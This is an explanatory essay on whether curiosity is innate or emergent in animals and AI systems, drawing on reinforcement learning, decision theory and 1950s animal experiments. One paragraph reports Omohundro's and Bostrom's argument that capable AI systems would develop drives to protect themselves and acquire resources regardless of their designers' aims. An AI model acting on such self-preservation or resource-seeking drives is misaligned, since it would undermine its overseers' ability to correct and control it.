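# Whether the desire to learn is innate or emergent in animals and artificial systems

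## What "innate" and "emergent" mean for a desire to learn

A desire to learn is a motive that makes an agent choose some of its actions because of what it will learn from them. An agent is anything that picks one action over another, whether an animal, a person or a computer program. Most people would call this motive curiosity. Psychologists began to study it in the late nineteenth century, and from the early 1990s computer scientists tried to build it into machines. Some computer scientists have since found programs that seek information even though nobody programmed them to. This revives the old question of whether the motive is built into animals or arises while they are learning to do something else.

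Around 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow found that monkeys would work on a mechanical puzzle without a food reward. Baldassarre (2019) describes this in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* as one of several observations that theories of the time struggled to explain. More recently, Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a program to play three slot machines with hidden odds, with only payouts counting as reward. The program still varied its choices early on, and varied them less as evidence accumulated.

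The monkey's curiosity may be innate and the program's emergent, but neither is certain. The monkey could have learned in infancy that fiddling with odd objects leads to good things, and the program already had its habit of trying out machines when it came to each new set. It is also unclear whether either of them wants to know anything.

### Learning, exploring and wanting to learn

An agent can have the ability to learn without the desire to. Engineers train an image classifier, for example, by showing it labelled photographs and adjusting its weights (its internal numbers) after each mistake. The classifier may learn a great deal this way, but it never picks the next photograph, so it makes no choices that could reveal a desire to learn.

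Exploring is closer to a desire to learn, but an agent can explore without its choices depending on what they reveal. In epsilon-greedy, the crudest method in machine learning, a program usually takes its best-known action but takes a random one on a small fraction of turns, say one in twenty. It will find new things, but only through random choices. Gwern Branwen's essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* describes a population of robots that pool their experience. Each robot sticks to one particular model of the world until it succeeds or wrecks itself, and the shared model learns from the result. The population explores very well even though no single robot in it is curious about anything.

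Trying unfamiliar things is therefore weak evidence that an agent wants to learn, since an agent choosing at random would try them too. A better test is a choice between options that differ only in what they reveal. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz et al., 2023) reviews a group of studies in which the subject gets the same food or money whichever option it picks, but one option also shows it something, such as a new picture or a hint about the coming reward. Humans and other animals consistently choose the informative option, which they would not do if they were choosing at random.

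Modirshanechi and colleagues also count the quick turn of the eyes or body toward anything new or surprising as perhaps the most basic form of curiosity. The reaction is so common across species that they think evolution hardwired it. It is a borderline case under the definition above. The reaction gathers information, and presumably evolved because it does, but the animal is responding to something already in front of it rather than choosing an action in order to learn from it. It seems safer to call this exploration, and perhaps something from which a desire to learn could develop.

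### Where the motive came from, and what it is for

A desire to learn is "innate", or "built in", if genes in an animal, or the designer's choice of reward or architecture in a machine, specify it before the individual begins to learn. It is "emergent" if learning or training toward something else produced it, without anything specifying it in advance as a goal or reward.

Whether a desire to learn is intrinsic or instrumental is a separate question from whether it is innate or emergent. Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Instrumental information-seeking means seeking information because it helps to reach another goal. Rentschler and Roberts give the instrumental example of a child playing hide-and-seek who checks the less familiar places because what she learns may help her win later rounds.

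Whether a desire to learn is innate or emergent is a separate question from whether it is intrinsic or instrumental, and all four combinations are possible. People easily confuse "innate" with "intrinsic" and "emergent" with "instrumental".

| | Information for its own sake | Information as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Built in** | A program whose designer adds a reward for meeting anything new | A program whose designer wrote in a formula for when finding out will pay |
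| **Emergent** | A student who took up chemistry to pass an exam and still reads it years later | The child at hide-and-seek |

The designer's formula in that table builds in information-seeking purely as a means, although most people picture innate curiosity as curiosity for its own sake. One such formula, for slot machines, is the Gittins index, a rule from 1979 that gives each machine a number reflecting both its likely payout and the value of what further pulls might reveal. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used it as a benchmark for its trained agents. A program with this rule written in tries an unfamiliar machine only when what it might learn is worth the payout it might give up.

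The chemistry student is the hardest case. She wanted the knowledge for the exam, but she is still reading long after it. A simple mechanism known to psychologists could explain this. If a dog repeatedly hears a bell before it is fed, it starts to find the bell itself rewarding, and psychologists call the bell a secondary reward. Finding things out might become rewarding to people in the same way, after it has led to other rewards often enough.

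Baldassarre would not call the result intrinsic motivation. He reserves that term for motives that generate reward through a primitive mechanism of their own, without any history of association, so for him a motive that is both acquired and intrinsic is close to a contradiction. That definition is legitimate, but it settles a question we would rather investigate. Here "intrinsic" describes only the motive's role. Even so, the student's case is hard to prove. She may read from habit, or because knowing chemistry makes her better company. More persuasive evidence would be that she keeps reading when it brings her nothing else, and preferably when she has to give something up to do it.

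The tests with useless information are also limited, because they provide evidence about the desire's role but very little about its origin. A monkey that chooses to learn what is coming, even though it can't use the information, may have been born wanting it or may have grown up in places where such information was useful.

Baldassarre separates a motive's function from its mechanism. This is a good answer to the objection that all animal curiosity is really a means because evolution kept it for the sake of survival and offspring. The function of novelty-seeking is biological fitness, which it serves later, when the animal uses what it has learned. The mechanism is whatever in the brain registers that something new has been learned, and it need not involve food or offspring. The question of role is about the mechanism, or what moves the animal now. Baldassarre also offers a practical way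 to tell curiosity from hunger. Hunger returns after every meal, while curiosity about a particular thing does not return once the animal has learned it, unless it forgets. This works for hunger, but it helps less to tell intrinsic from instrumental curiosity, since the child at hide-and-seek also stops checking a place once she knows what she needs to know about it.

An innate trait may not be visible at birth. In the simulations of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), evolution gave neural networks dispositions that made no detectable difference to their starting performance but let them learn about ten times faster. A built-in motive could also stay hidden until learning begins. A behaviour's origin can also change over generations. *Evolving Self-supervised Neural Networks* (2019) describes the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour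 that individuals at first have to learn can become partly innate through ordinary Darwinian selection, because those born closer to the behaviour have less to learn.

### Reinforcement learning and its two loops

Most of the machine cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. At each step the program receives a description of its situation, the *state*. It chooses an *action*. It then gets a number, the *reward*, from a scoring rule that the designer wrote. The program's way of choosing actions given what it has observed is its *policy*, and training alters the policy so as to raise the total reward it can expect. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, so that the quantity to raise is

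r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the very next reward matters. If it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full. The *task reward* is the reward for success at the job. A designer may add a *curiosity reward*, computed from the program's own experience, for novelty, surprise or improved prediction.

Any such program has to balance exploration, which means learning about other options, against exploitation, which means using the best option it knows. Exploration can be worthwhile even if the program's only goal is to maximize its reward. For example, a program might choose between two slot machines that each pay one coin or nothing, where each machine's chance of paying could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The first has paid on six of ten pulls. The second is untried, so the best guess is that it pays half the time. With one pull left,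 the first machine is the better choice. With ninety left, trying the second machine five times costs about half a coin in expected winnings. If it turns out to pay nine times in ten, switching to it earns roughly 25 extra coins over the remaining 85 pulls.

Training can lead a program to act on that reason even if nobody writes it in. Wang and colleagues trained a network on this kind of problem. They gave it 100 pulls on a pair of machines, then wiped its short-term memory, drew new odds and started again, for 20,000 rounds. After each pull, the network received its last action and the reward that followed. Then they froze the weights and gave it new pairs. It still adapted to each pair during the round, because its choices depended on the round's whole history, which it carried in its short-term memory.

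Learning happens here at two speeds. In the *outer loop*, training slowly changes the network's weights over many tasks. In the *inner loop*, the trained network quickly learns about the task in front of it without changing its weights. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning how to learn. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) describes it as a "slow" learning algorithm that learns the weights, which store a "fast" one.

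The inner loop can differ from the outer one. Wang and colleagues stress that the learned procedure can have its own approach to exploration, which nobody designed. In the set-up of Duan and his co-authors, the program plays several episodes of the same task and is rewarded for its total across all of them, with no explicit reward for exploring. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that counting the reward over all the episodes creates an implicit need to explore quickly at the start.

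### Is training more like evolution or more like a lifetime?

Whether a network's habit of exploring is innate or learned depends on which biological process one compares training to, and researchers disagree about that.

One view compares training a neural network to evolution. Evolution slowly shaped the genome to produce a brain that learns quickly within a lifetime, much as training slowly adjusts the weights to produce a network that learns quickly within a task. On this view, a newly trained network is like a newborn, and whatever is in its weights when it is first used is innate. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) makes a version of this argument, suggesting that training a network from random weights may have more in common with simulating evolution than with an adult learning a new concept.

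The rival comparison, which Steven Byrnes makes in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, matches training to learning within a lifetime. The genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, and an adult's thinking to the trained program. The programmers take the place of evolution. Under this comparison, everything the network picks up in training counts as learned, including the same habit of exploring.

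Byrnes was writing about how people will come to build human-level AI, not about curiosity. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* isn't about curiosity either, but it gives the most concrete reason for doubting the evolutionary comparison. At a conservative two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. Evolution then takes a single step, and death erases what the brain learned. Pope argues that nobody trains AI systems that way.

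This seems right about most training but less right about meta-reinforcement learning. Wang et al. trained a network over 20,000 short "lives" of 100 pulls each, wiping its memory between them and carrying over only the weights. This structure resembles evolution's, though the proportions are very different. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on this, thought the meta-learning work he had seen mostly tuned a few settings in algorithms that humans wrote. That description doesn't fit well when nobody wrote the learning procedure inside the network.

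Neither comparison fits language models neatly. Companies first train these programs to predict text, a stage the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described it as a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot already built in. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning, not the knowledge itself, since about three gigabytes of DNA cannot hold the setting of every connection in a brain. Karpathy partly agreed, but replied that training on text produces both knowledge and the ability to learn from the prompt. Patel's objection probably applies less to motives than to knowledge, because a taste for novelty takes far less information to specify than a large body of facts.

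Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that training falls somewhere between human evolution and on-the-spot human learning (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He placed in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its prompt or history without changing its weights, between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a model's habits are "really" innate.

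The ordinary definitions also use different baselines for animals and machines. An animal's trait is called innate if it comes from the genes rather than the individual's experience, and a machine's if it comes from the designer's specification rather than training. Suppose that natural selection favoured monkeys that left more offspring, and curiosity spread because curious monkeys left more. Suppose also that training favoured networks that collected more coins, and exploration developed because networks that explored collected more. The two processes are much the same, yet the monkeys' curiosity would usually be called innate and the networks' exploration emergent.

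Neither label is wrong, but each is incomplete unless we specify a process. The monkey's curiosity would be innate relative to its own life and emergent relative to natural selection. The network's exploration is emergent relative to its designers' specification, but already present when the network is given a new pair of slot machines. In a language model, a habit can also arise within a single conversation and leave no trace in the weights. Any account of where a desire to learn comes from needs to specify which of these processes is meant, and calling a model's curiosity "learned" is not specific enough.

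## Formal arguments that any goal gives a reason to learn

An agent that cares only about food, money or winning at chess can still have a reason to learn, because what it learns may help it choose better. If nearly every goal supplies such a reason, a desire to learn could emerge without evolution or a designer specifying it. Decision theorists, who study how to choose under uncertainty, have a theorem that goals generally do supply this reason, with conditions exact enough to show when the reason exists and when it ends.

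### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967 in a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chances from one fact, that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything she knows about the race. On the theory of probability Ayer was attacking, both numbers are correct, and Ayer asked why she should then prefer the second. Good replied that the second leads to better bets. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage.

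Good's agent maximises expected utility. It scores each act by how good the possible outcomes would be, weighted by how likely it thinks they are, and takes the act with the highest score. Suppose it can either choose now or first make an observation that costs nothing. The two plans are worth:

Choosing now: max over a of Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

Looking first: Σₑ P(e) × [max over a of Σₛ P(s|e) U(a, s)]

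Here a is an act, s is a possible state of the world, e is a possible result of the observation, and U(a, s) is how good act a would be in state s. The first line uses one act for every result, while the second uses the best act for each result.

The proof starts with a*, the best act if the agent chooses without looking. After any result e, the agent can still take a*, so the act it chooses must be at least as good, given e. This is true for every e, so it is also true on average. Looking doesn't change the world, so the average value of taking a* after every result equals the value of taking a* now. Looking first is therefore worth at least as much as choosing now. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set one tax regime for the whole United States or pick the best one for each state. The second plan can't raise less income in total, because the government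 can still use the national regime in any state.

The value of information is the second line minus the first. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the same act would be among the best after every result. This is an expected value, so a racing tip may still lead the bettor to the wrong horse. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to observations that make something more or less probable without making it certain.

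### A choice between a known and an unknown option

Real agents usually have to give up something to get information, often a turn. Suppose a known option yields a reward of 0.5 every turn. An unknown option yields either 1 every turn, with probability 0.4, or always nothing. Trying the unknown option once reveals which.

With one turn left, the agent should take the known option, which yields 0.5, because the unknown option yields only 0.4 on average. With N turns left, it can try the unknown option first, then stay with it if it yields a reward and switch if it doesn't. This yields N with probability 0.4 and 0.5(N − 1) with probability 0.6, for an expected total of 0.7N − 0.3. Taking the known option every turn yields 0.5N.

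| Turns left | Known option throughout | Try the unknown option first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Trying the option is worthwhile when the agent has at least two turns, and Good's formula explains why. If the agent could learn which kind of option it faced without having to try it, it would expect a total of 0.7N, which is 0.2N more than it would expect without the information. Trying the option loses 0.3 on average, because 60 percent of the time the agent gives up a payout of 0.5. That loss is fixed, while the value of the information grows with the number of turns left to use it.

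The agent also needs a memory. Without one, its later choices can't depend on the first payout. It can only take the unknown option on some number of turns, m, and the known one on the rest, which earns 0.4m + 0.5(N − m). That total is highest when m is zero, so trying the unknown option gains nothing, however long the game lasts. Rentschler and Roberts tested both conditions, memory and a long enough future, on trained programs.

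Discounting future rewards has much the same effect as shortening the game. If the game never ends, trying the unknown option is worthwhile only when the discount factor γ is above one third. A more impatient agent with the same goal and beliefs has no reason to learn what the option yields.

### Planning over one's own uncertainty

This reasoning extends to problems that involve a series of decisions through Bayes-adaptive planning, in which the agent treats its own beliefs as part of its situation. An action then changes both the world and the beliefs that guide the agent's later choices. A planner that maximizes expected total reward will explore when doing so raises that total, even without a bonus for novelty.

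In the two-option example, the agent's belief is a single number, p, the probability that the unknown option is the good one. With n turns left, the most it can expect is

V(n, p) = the larger of 0.5 + V(n − 1, p) and pn + 0.5(1 − p)(n − 1)

The first quantity is the value of taking the known option and facing the same question next turn, and the second is the value of trying the unknown one. Working backwards from the last turn shows that, with n turns left, the agent should try the unknown option whenever p is above 1/(n + 1). That threshold is 1/2 with one turn left, 1/11 with ten, and 1/100 with 99. An observer would probably call this agent curious in a long game and cautious in a short one, although its goal is the same in both.

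A fully Bayes-adaptive agent therefore needs no separate desire to learn. It seeks information only as a means to its goal. This behavior may be built in, as when an agent is designed to compute the Gittins index, or emergent, if a network trained on payouts learns to approximate that calculation.

### Why very different goals might agree

Good's proof does not depend on what the agent wants, so U can measure money, chess wins or offspring. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) repeats the proof with reproductive value in place of utility, and again finds that the expected value of information is never negative.

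Stephen Omohundro made a broader argument in 2008 that sufficiently capable AI systems would develop several of the same drives, such as drives to acquire resources and protect themselves, whatever their designers had asked of them. Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would want some of the same things as means to those goals, including better reasoning and more information.

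Good's theorem supports the claim that any goal gives an agent a reason to learn, but only to learn facts that could change its own choices. These facts differ between agents, so a chess program has a use for knowledge about endgames and a farmer for knowledge about the weather. Both have a reason to want some knowledge, and perhaps to learn about a few generally useful subjects, such as how other agents will react to them.

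Some goals also leave very little to find out. If the known option in the example yielded 1 a turn, the unknown one could never beat it, so it wouldn't be worth trying however many turns there were. An agent that can already get everything it wants has no instrumental reason to investigate anything, except perhaps threats to its ability to keep getting it.

An agent can also have a reason to learn without having a motive to. It might be better off looking and still not look, because it can't do the calculation or because its training never rewarded the habit. The theorem describes what an ideal agent would do, so it is evidence about actual animals and programs only to the extent that evolution or training has made them resemble one.

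### Where the theorem fails

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions. The agent's choices must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, it must act later as it now expects to, and its probabilities must obey some technical rules. Philosophers have found exceptions for each condition.

In some cases, learning about a thing spoils it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it is dry, so it can't be used later. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and ruin the novel, so she does better to choose without it.

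Other exceptions involve an agent that can't trust its later self. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a brain worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner should skip the experiment. The agent without memory is a more ordinary example, since it also fails to use what it has seen.

Ahmed and Salow offer a stranger case, in which perception is inexact. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A viewer who glances at it can locate the hand to within one position. She can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each of which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she should buy neither. If she looks and the hand is at 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so she buys "even" and loses. If the hand is at an even position, she buys "odd" and loses.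 She knows all this in advance, so she should refuse to look, even for free. Good's proof fails here because it assumes that the things she might learn don't overlap, and here they do. Whether perception ever works like this is controversial, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the answer isn't obviously no.

Their second case concerns attitudes to risk. Many people would take a 10 percent chance of $5 million over an 11 percent chance of $1 million, but would also take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Both choices can be set up as a draw from 100 tickets in which only the first eleven affect which option is better. If someone with these preferences learns that one of those eleven has come up, the two choices become identical. She will then have to go against one of her original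 preferences, and in that choice she would rather not have been told. Standard decision theory treats such preferences as irrational, but not every decision theorist agrees.

Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with a weaker rule: make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. Looking is the usual way to do this, but a gambler could instead program a computer to bet one way if a coin is made of silver and the other way if it isn't, and never learn which it was. This complicates the argument from goals to curiosity, because an animal whose reflexes respond to the right cues also makes its acts depend on how the world is. It gets some of the benefit that Good described without wanting to learn anything.

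Most of these cases are too contrived to matter much to a foraging animal or a program playing slot machines. It matters far more that Good assumes the information is free, meaning that getting it takes no money or time and uses up no other opportunities. An animal that stops to investigate something gives up feeding time and may meet a predator. Investigating is worthwhile only if the information is worth more than what the animal loses or risks to get it, and often it isn't.

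Calculating that value also takes a lot of computation. A creature with four possible moves at each step has about a million ten-step plans and more than a trillion twenty-step plans, even without counting the ways each plan could branch depending on what the creature sees. Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is possible for small problems like the one above but infeasible in an environment as complex as a forest, so real agents have to rely on shortcuts.

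The theorem also predicts that the motive to learn will stop once no possible answer would change the agent's choice, because the information then has zero value and is not worth giving up anything to get. The argument fits the evidence worst here, because the humans and other animals in the experiments that Modirshanechi and colleagues reviewed also chose useless information. Someone defending an instrumental account could reply that the subjects didn't know the information was useless, or that they were following a habit that is useful in ordinary life. Both replies are reasonable, but if either is right, the subjects were not calculating the value of that particular piece of information.

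### Nagel's question

If other goals already give a reason to learn, a separate desire for knowledge looks redundant. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) raises this problem in *Natural curiosity* about the octopus, which explores and plays with nearly anything dropped into its tank. She asks why an octopus, even if it has to know a great deal to survive, couldn't learn it all by trial and error, driven by something simpler such as hunger.

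She accepts that this sometimes works. Her example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It became better than any human without a curiosity reward. But chess is an unusually easy environment to learn in, because the whole board is visible and a game lasts about 40 moves a side, so the program soon finds out whether it played well.

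Animals rarely get such help. They see only a small part of their surroundings at any time, and food and mates are scarce among many other sights and smells. Nagel compares this to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player searches a 99-room labyrinth. The first reward is a key at the end of a precise route over ladders and ropes, and by one estimate random play reaches it once in 500,000 attempts. According to results from 2020, MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, scored no points in a million rounds of training on the game score alone. An average human scores about 4,700.

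An animal can't learn a long chain of actions from hunger if it never completes the chain by accident. Nagel adds, following Baldassarre, that animals learn poorly when a reward comes long after the behaviour that earned it. Curiosity avoids both problems by rewarding the animal along the way. The animal learns how its surroundings work before it needs to, and can later combine what it has learned to get food. In a lecture that year, *Knowledge and surprise*, she added that such general learning is useful because many observable features of the world are systematically connected to the things an animal needs.

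Her answer, then, is that curiosity speeds up learning. It makes knowledge a goal in its own right instead of a by-product of pursuing other goals, and animals that find learning rewarding will tend to outcompete those that learn only through food rewards. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because an ideal planner in the labyrinth would work out that unexplored rooms might contain something valuable and would explore them for that reason. MuZero planned ahead, but mostly about outcomes it had already learned to predict. A built-in desire to learn would therefore substitute for the ideal planner's calculation in learners that cannot do it.

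This explains well why curiosity would be useful, but less well where it comes from. If a program does better after a scientist adds a curiosity reward, that shows the reward helps. An animal could get similar help if discovery had become a secondary reward for it, and Nagel herself accepts that such learned rewards can support quite complex behaviour.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that curiosity differs sharply from ordinary inquiry. In his view, people and animals judge an ordinary inquiry against their current goals, and judge what they are curious about against long-standing interests and values. For example, someone who likes wildlife walks over to see what is moving in a tree, although none of her plans depend on the answer. Curiosity would then be a long-term investment, close to Good's reason to learn. Nagel objects that it is hard to say which interest or value an octopus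 serves by playing with a plastic toy. This seems a fair objection to the idea that the animal weighs its interests, but a weaker one to the idea that curiosity evolved because it tended to benefit animals.

### Active inference

Some neuroscientists make the more ambitious claim that information-seeking follows from the basic principle by which any self-organising system works. Their theory, active inference, is based on variational free energy, which measures how badly a system's beliefs account for its observations. Free energy is never lower than the surprise of those observations, meaning how improbable they are under the system's model of the world. According to the theory, a system can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action.

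To plan ahead, the agent has to consider observations it hasn't made yet, so it minimises *expected* free energy. For a plan π, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write this approximately as

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(Q(x|o) ‖ Q(x|π))]

Here o is a future observation, x is the hidden state of the world, Q is the agent's beliefs, and E is an average over what the agent expects to see. The distribution p̃ gives high probability to the observations the agent wants, so the first term is low when a plan should lead to them. In the second term, D measures how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs, and its average is the expected information gain. This term is subtracted, so an agent that minimises G will seek information.

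Unlike the value of information, the information term counts what an agent learns even if the agent will never use it. In the two-option example, Good's agent takes the known option on the last turn, because it has no later turn in which to use what the unknown one reveals. An active inference agent would still credit the unknown option with an information gain of about 0.67 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Whether it then chooses that option depends on how strongly it prefers the higher payout. The theory therefore fits the experiments with useless information more easily than Good's theorem does.

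Supporters of expected free energy count it as an advantage that its information term arises from the theory, whereas other approaches add one by hand. They argue that a system that must minimise free energy must also minimise it in the future, and since the future is uncertain, it must minimise the expected amount. Millidge and colleagues reject the last step. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for beliefs that move far from where they started. Extended unchanged into the future, it penalises plans that would change the agent's beliefs, which are the plans it would learn from, so the agent avoids information. Expected free energy is this extended quantity minus the information gain, so the agent's curiosity comes from the subtraction and not from minimising free energy.

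*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) makes the same objection, and adds that expected free energy lacks the link to surprise that made the original quantity useful. Millidge and his co-authors still wanted to keep the exploration, so they proposed starting from the gap between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants, which also produces an information term.

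*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) offers a partial reply. It proves that an agent can arrive at expected free energy by minimising ordinary variational free energy, provided that its model includes extra assumptions called epistemic priors. A follow-up, *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025), gives the form of one of these priors, which makes an action more probable in advance the more uncertain the agent is about the state it will lead to. The follow-up also supplies a practical procedure, which the proof did not include.

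This makes the mathematics consistent, but it doesn't show that curiosity emerges without being built in. Someone has to choose the epistemic priors, which are designed to favour uncertain outcomes. An agent built this way has an innate desire to learn, even though its designer expressed that desire as a belief about which actions are likely rather than as a reward.

The foundations of expected free energy also remain unsettled. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried to derive the four formulas in common use from a single definition. The first definition they examined yields all four but has no rigorous justification so far. The second has a justification but yields only two, which do not include the formula with an explicit term for information gain.

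## Experiments on animals that explore without other rewards

Good's theorem describes an ideal agent. In the 1950s, psychologists looked for a desire to learn in real animals, mostly rats and monkeys. The leading theory of motivation at the time did not account for curiosity.

The American psychologist Clark Hull developed that theory and gave it its best-known form in 1943. A bodily need, such as a lack of food, produces a *drive*, an uncomfortable tension that pushes the animal to act. If an action reduces the drive, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it. On this view, food is rewarding because it reduces hunger. The textbook chapter *Competence motivation* describes Hull's theory as dominant in the psychology of motivation through the late 1930s and the 1940s.

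Hull's followers distinguished primary drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, which are unlearned, from secondary drives, which an animal acquires by association. For example, a rat that has been shocked in a white box acquires a fear of the box, and this secondary drive will later make it work to get out even when the current is off.

Exploring meets no obvious bodily need, so drive theorists had to treat it as secondary. A hungry rat that wanders sometimes finds food, and after finding it this way often enough, the rat might wander even when full. Or perhaps strange places frighten the rat, and inspecting them is rewarding because finding them safe reduces its fear. Either way, the desire to learn would be emergent, a by-product of learning to eat and stay out of danger.

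### Puzzles, windows and mazes

In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported giving eight rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle, a hinged flap held shut by a pin, a hook and a hasp. Nothing was behind the flap, but the monkeys opened it anyway and got better with practice. When the experimenters later added food, it tended to disrupt the monkeys' performance, which one would not expect if they had been solving the puzzle as an indirect way to get food.

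Harlow concluded that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things. In his 1961 textbook *The Motivation of Behavior*, Judson Brown accepted Harlow's observations but not his conclusion. Brown thought Hull's theory was probably the most useful account of motivation then available, and his chapter is valuable as a record of the experiments and as a defence of Hull's theory against them.

In a 1953 experiment, Robert Butler put each monkey alone in a dimly lit box with opaque walls and two small doors, one yellow and one blue. Only the blue door would open, and pushing it let the monkey look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to push the blue door and ignore the yellow one, even though the view was their only reward. In later tests by Butler and Harlow, most of them kept doing this for many hours. Butler also found that monkeys opened the door more often the longer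 they had gone without anything to look at.

According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, which draws on Butler and Harlow's 1954 report, a toy train on the other side was a strong incentive for the monkeys and a bowl of fruit a weaker one. This counts against the idea that they were looking for food, but it doesn't show what they were looking for. Humphrey (1972), who studied the visual preferences of rhesus monkeys, warned that a preference for one sight over another doesn't by itself explain why the monkeys have it. They may have found the train interesting or just enjoyed the sight of it.

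K. C. Montgomery put rats in a Y-shaped maze where one arm led to a large open box full of rectangular blocks that they could explore, and the rats learned to choose that arm. He and a colleague, Segall, found that rats would also learn to tell black from white for the same reward. The learning matters because a rat that moves around a maze may just be restless. By Hull's own standard, a reward is something that makes an animal repeat whatever led to it, so the chance to explore was a reward.

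Montgomery also tested a simpler explanation of exploring. A rat at a fork tends to take a different arm from the one it took last time, possibly because it is tired of making the same turn. But when he changed what the rats saw from one run to the next, they repeated the turn, which showed that they were avoiding the scenery rather than the movement. Murray Glanzer then found that rats switched arms more often after he kept them in the arm they had just chosen, and usually less often after they waited outside the maze.

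In 1954, Myers and Neal Miller, one of Hull's best-known followers, looked for a drive that rats had learned through hunger, but found no evidence of one. Their rats did learn to touch a door that let them into the other half of a two-compartment box, and Myers and Miller attributed this to exploration.

### Fear, escape and old habits

Brown replied to Butler that a monkey shut alone in a dim box is probably anxious, and that seeing other monkeys or the familiar laboratory would calm it. The relief would then reward it for opening the door. He pointed out that monkeys will not learn to open the door to look at a large dog or to hear recordings of other monkeys in distress.

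This fits Brown's explanation, but it is equally consistent with the monkey being curious and also afraid of dogs. Other observations in his chapter suggest that fear more often hinders exploration. Rats resist leaving their home cage to explore a raised runway, and young chimpanzees avoid strange objects until they have been around them for a long time. Animals explore some objects more and more before losing interest, as if fear had to wear off before curiosity could start. If fear made them explore, they should explore most at the beginning. A defender of Brown's explanation could say that mild fear encourages exploration and strong fear prevents it, but testing this would require measuring fear separately from exploration.

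Brown suggested that the reward for Montgomery's rats was more space, since the new place was also bigger and other experiments had shown that rats will work for a chance to run. Chapman and Levy controlled for this in 1957 and concluded that novelty was rewarding even without the extra room, although the effect disappeared when the rats were hungry. This is odd if rats explore because exploring has led to food, since hunger should strengthen that habit. But the evidence on hunger is mixed, as two other experimenters found that hungry rats explored a complex maze much more than well-fed ones.

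Brown also doubted that the "new" objects in these experiments were new to the animals. Laboratory chow often comes in rectangular pellets about the colour of wood. A rat may sniff at a wooden block because it looks like food the rat has eaten before, which would explain its interest without a curiosity drive. This is the most specific form of the secondary-drive theory, and the experiments could not rule it out because the experimenters had not controlled what the rats had seen and eaten before.

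One argument against explaining exploration by learned rewards is that learned rewards lose their effect. If a bell stops leading to food, a dog eventually stops caring about it, yet Harlow's monkeys kept taking puzzles apart without getting anything for it. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because habits that have been rewarded only occasionally are slow to disappear, and outside a laboratory searching is only ever rewarded occasionally. A few hours of unrewarded puzzles might do little to weaken a habit that a monkey had spent years acquiring.

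Brown's best point was that psychologists were explaining behaviour in a circular way. If an animal approached a strange object, they inferred curiosity, and if it stayed away, they inferred fear. They then used the curiosity or fear to explain what the animal had done. No behaviour could prove such an explanation wrong, so it was of little use. Experimenters can avoid this problem by measuring the supposed cause before they observe the behaviour. Butler did this when he varied the hours his monkeys had gone without a view, and so did experimenters who counted how often an animal had already met an object.

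Brown also noticed that Harlow's view might be closer to Hull's than Harlow thought. If a monkey has a drive to see, then seeing presumably reduces it. That would still be a drive-reduction theory, but one in which some drives don't come from bodily needs.

### A drive of its own

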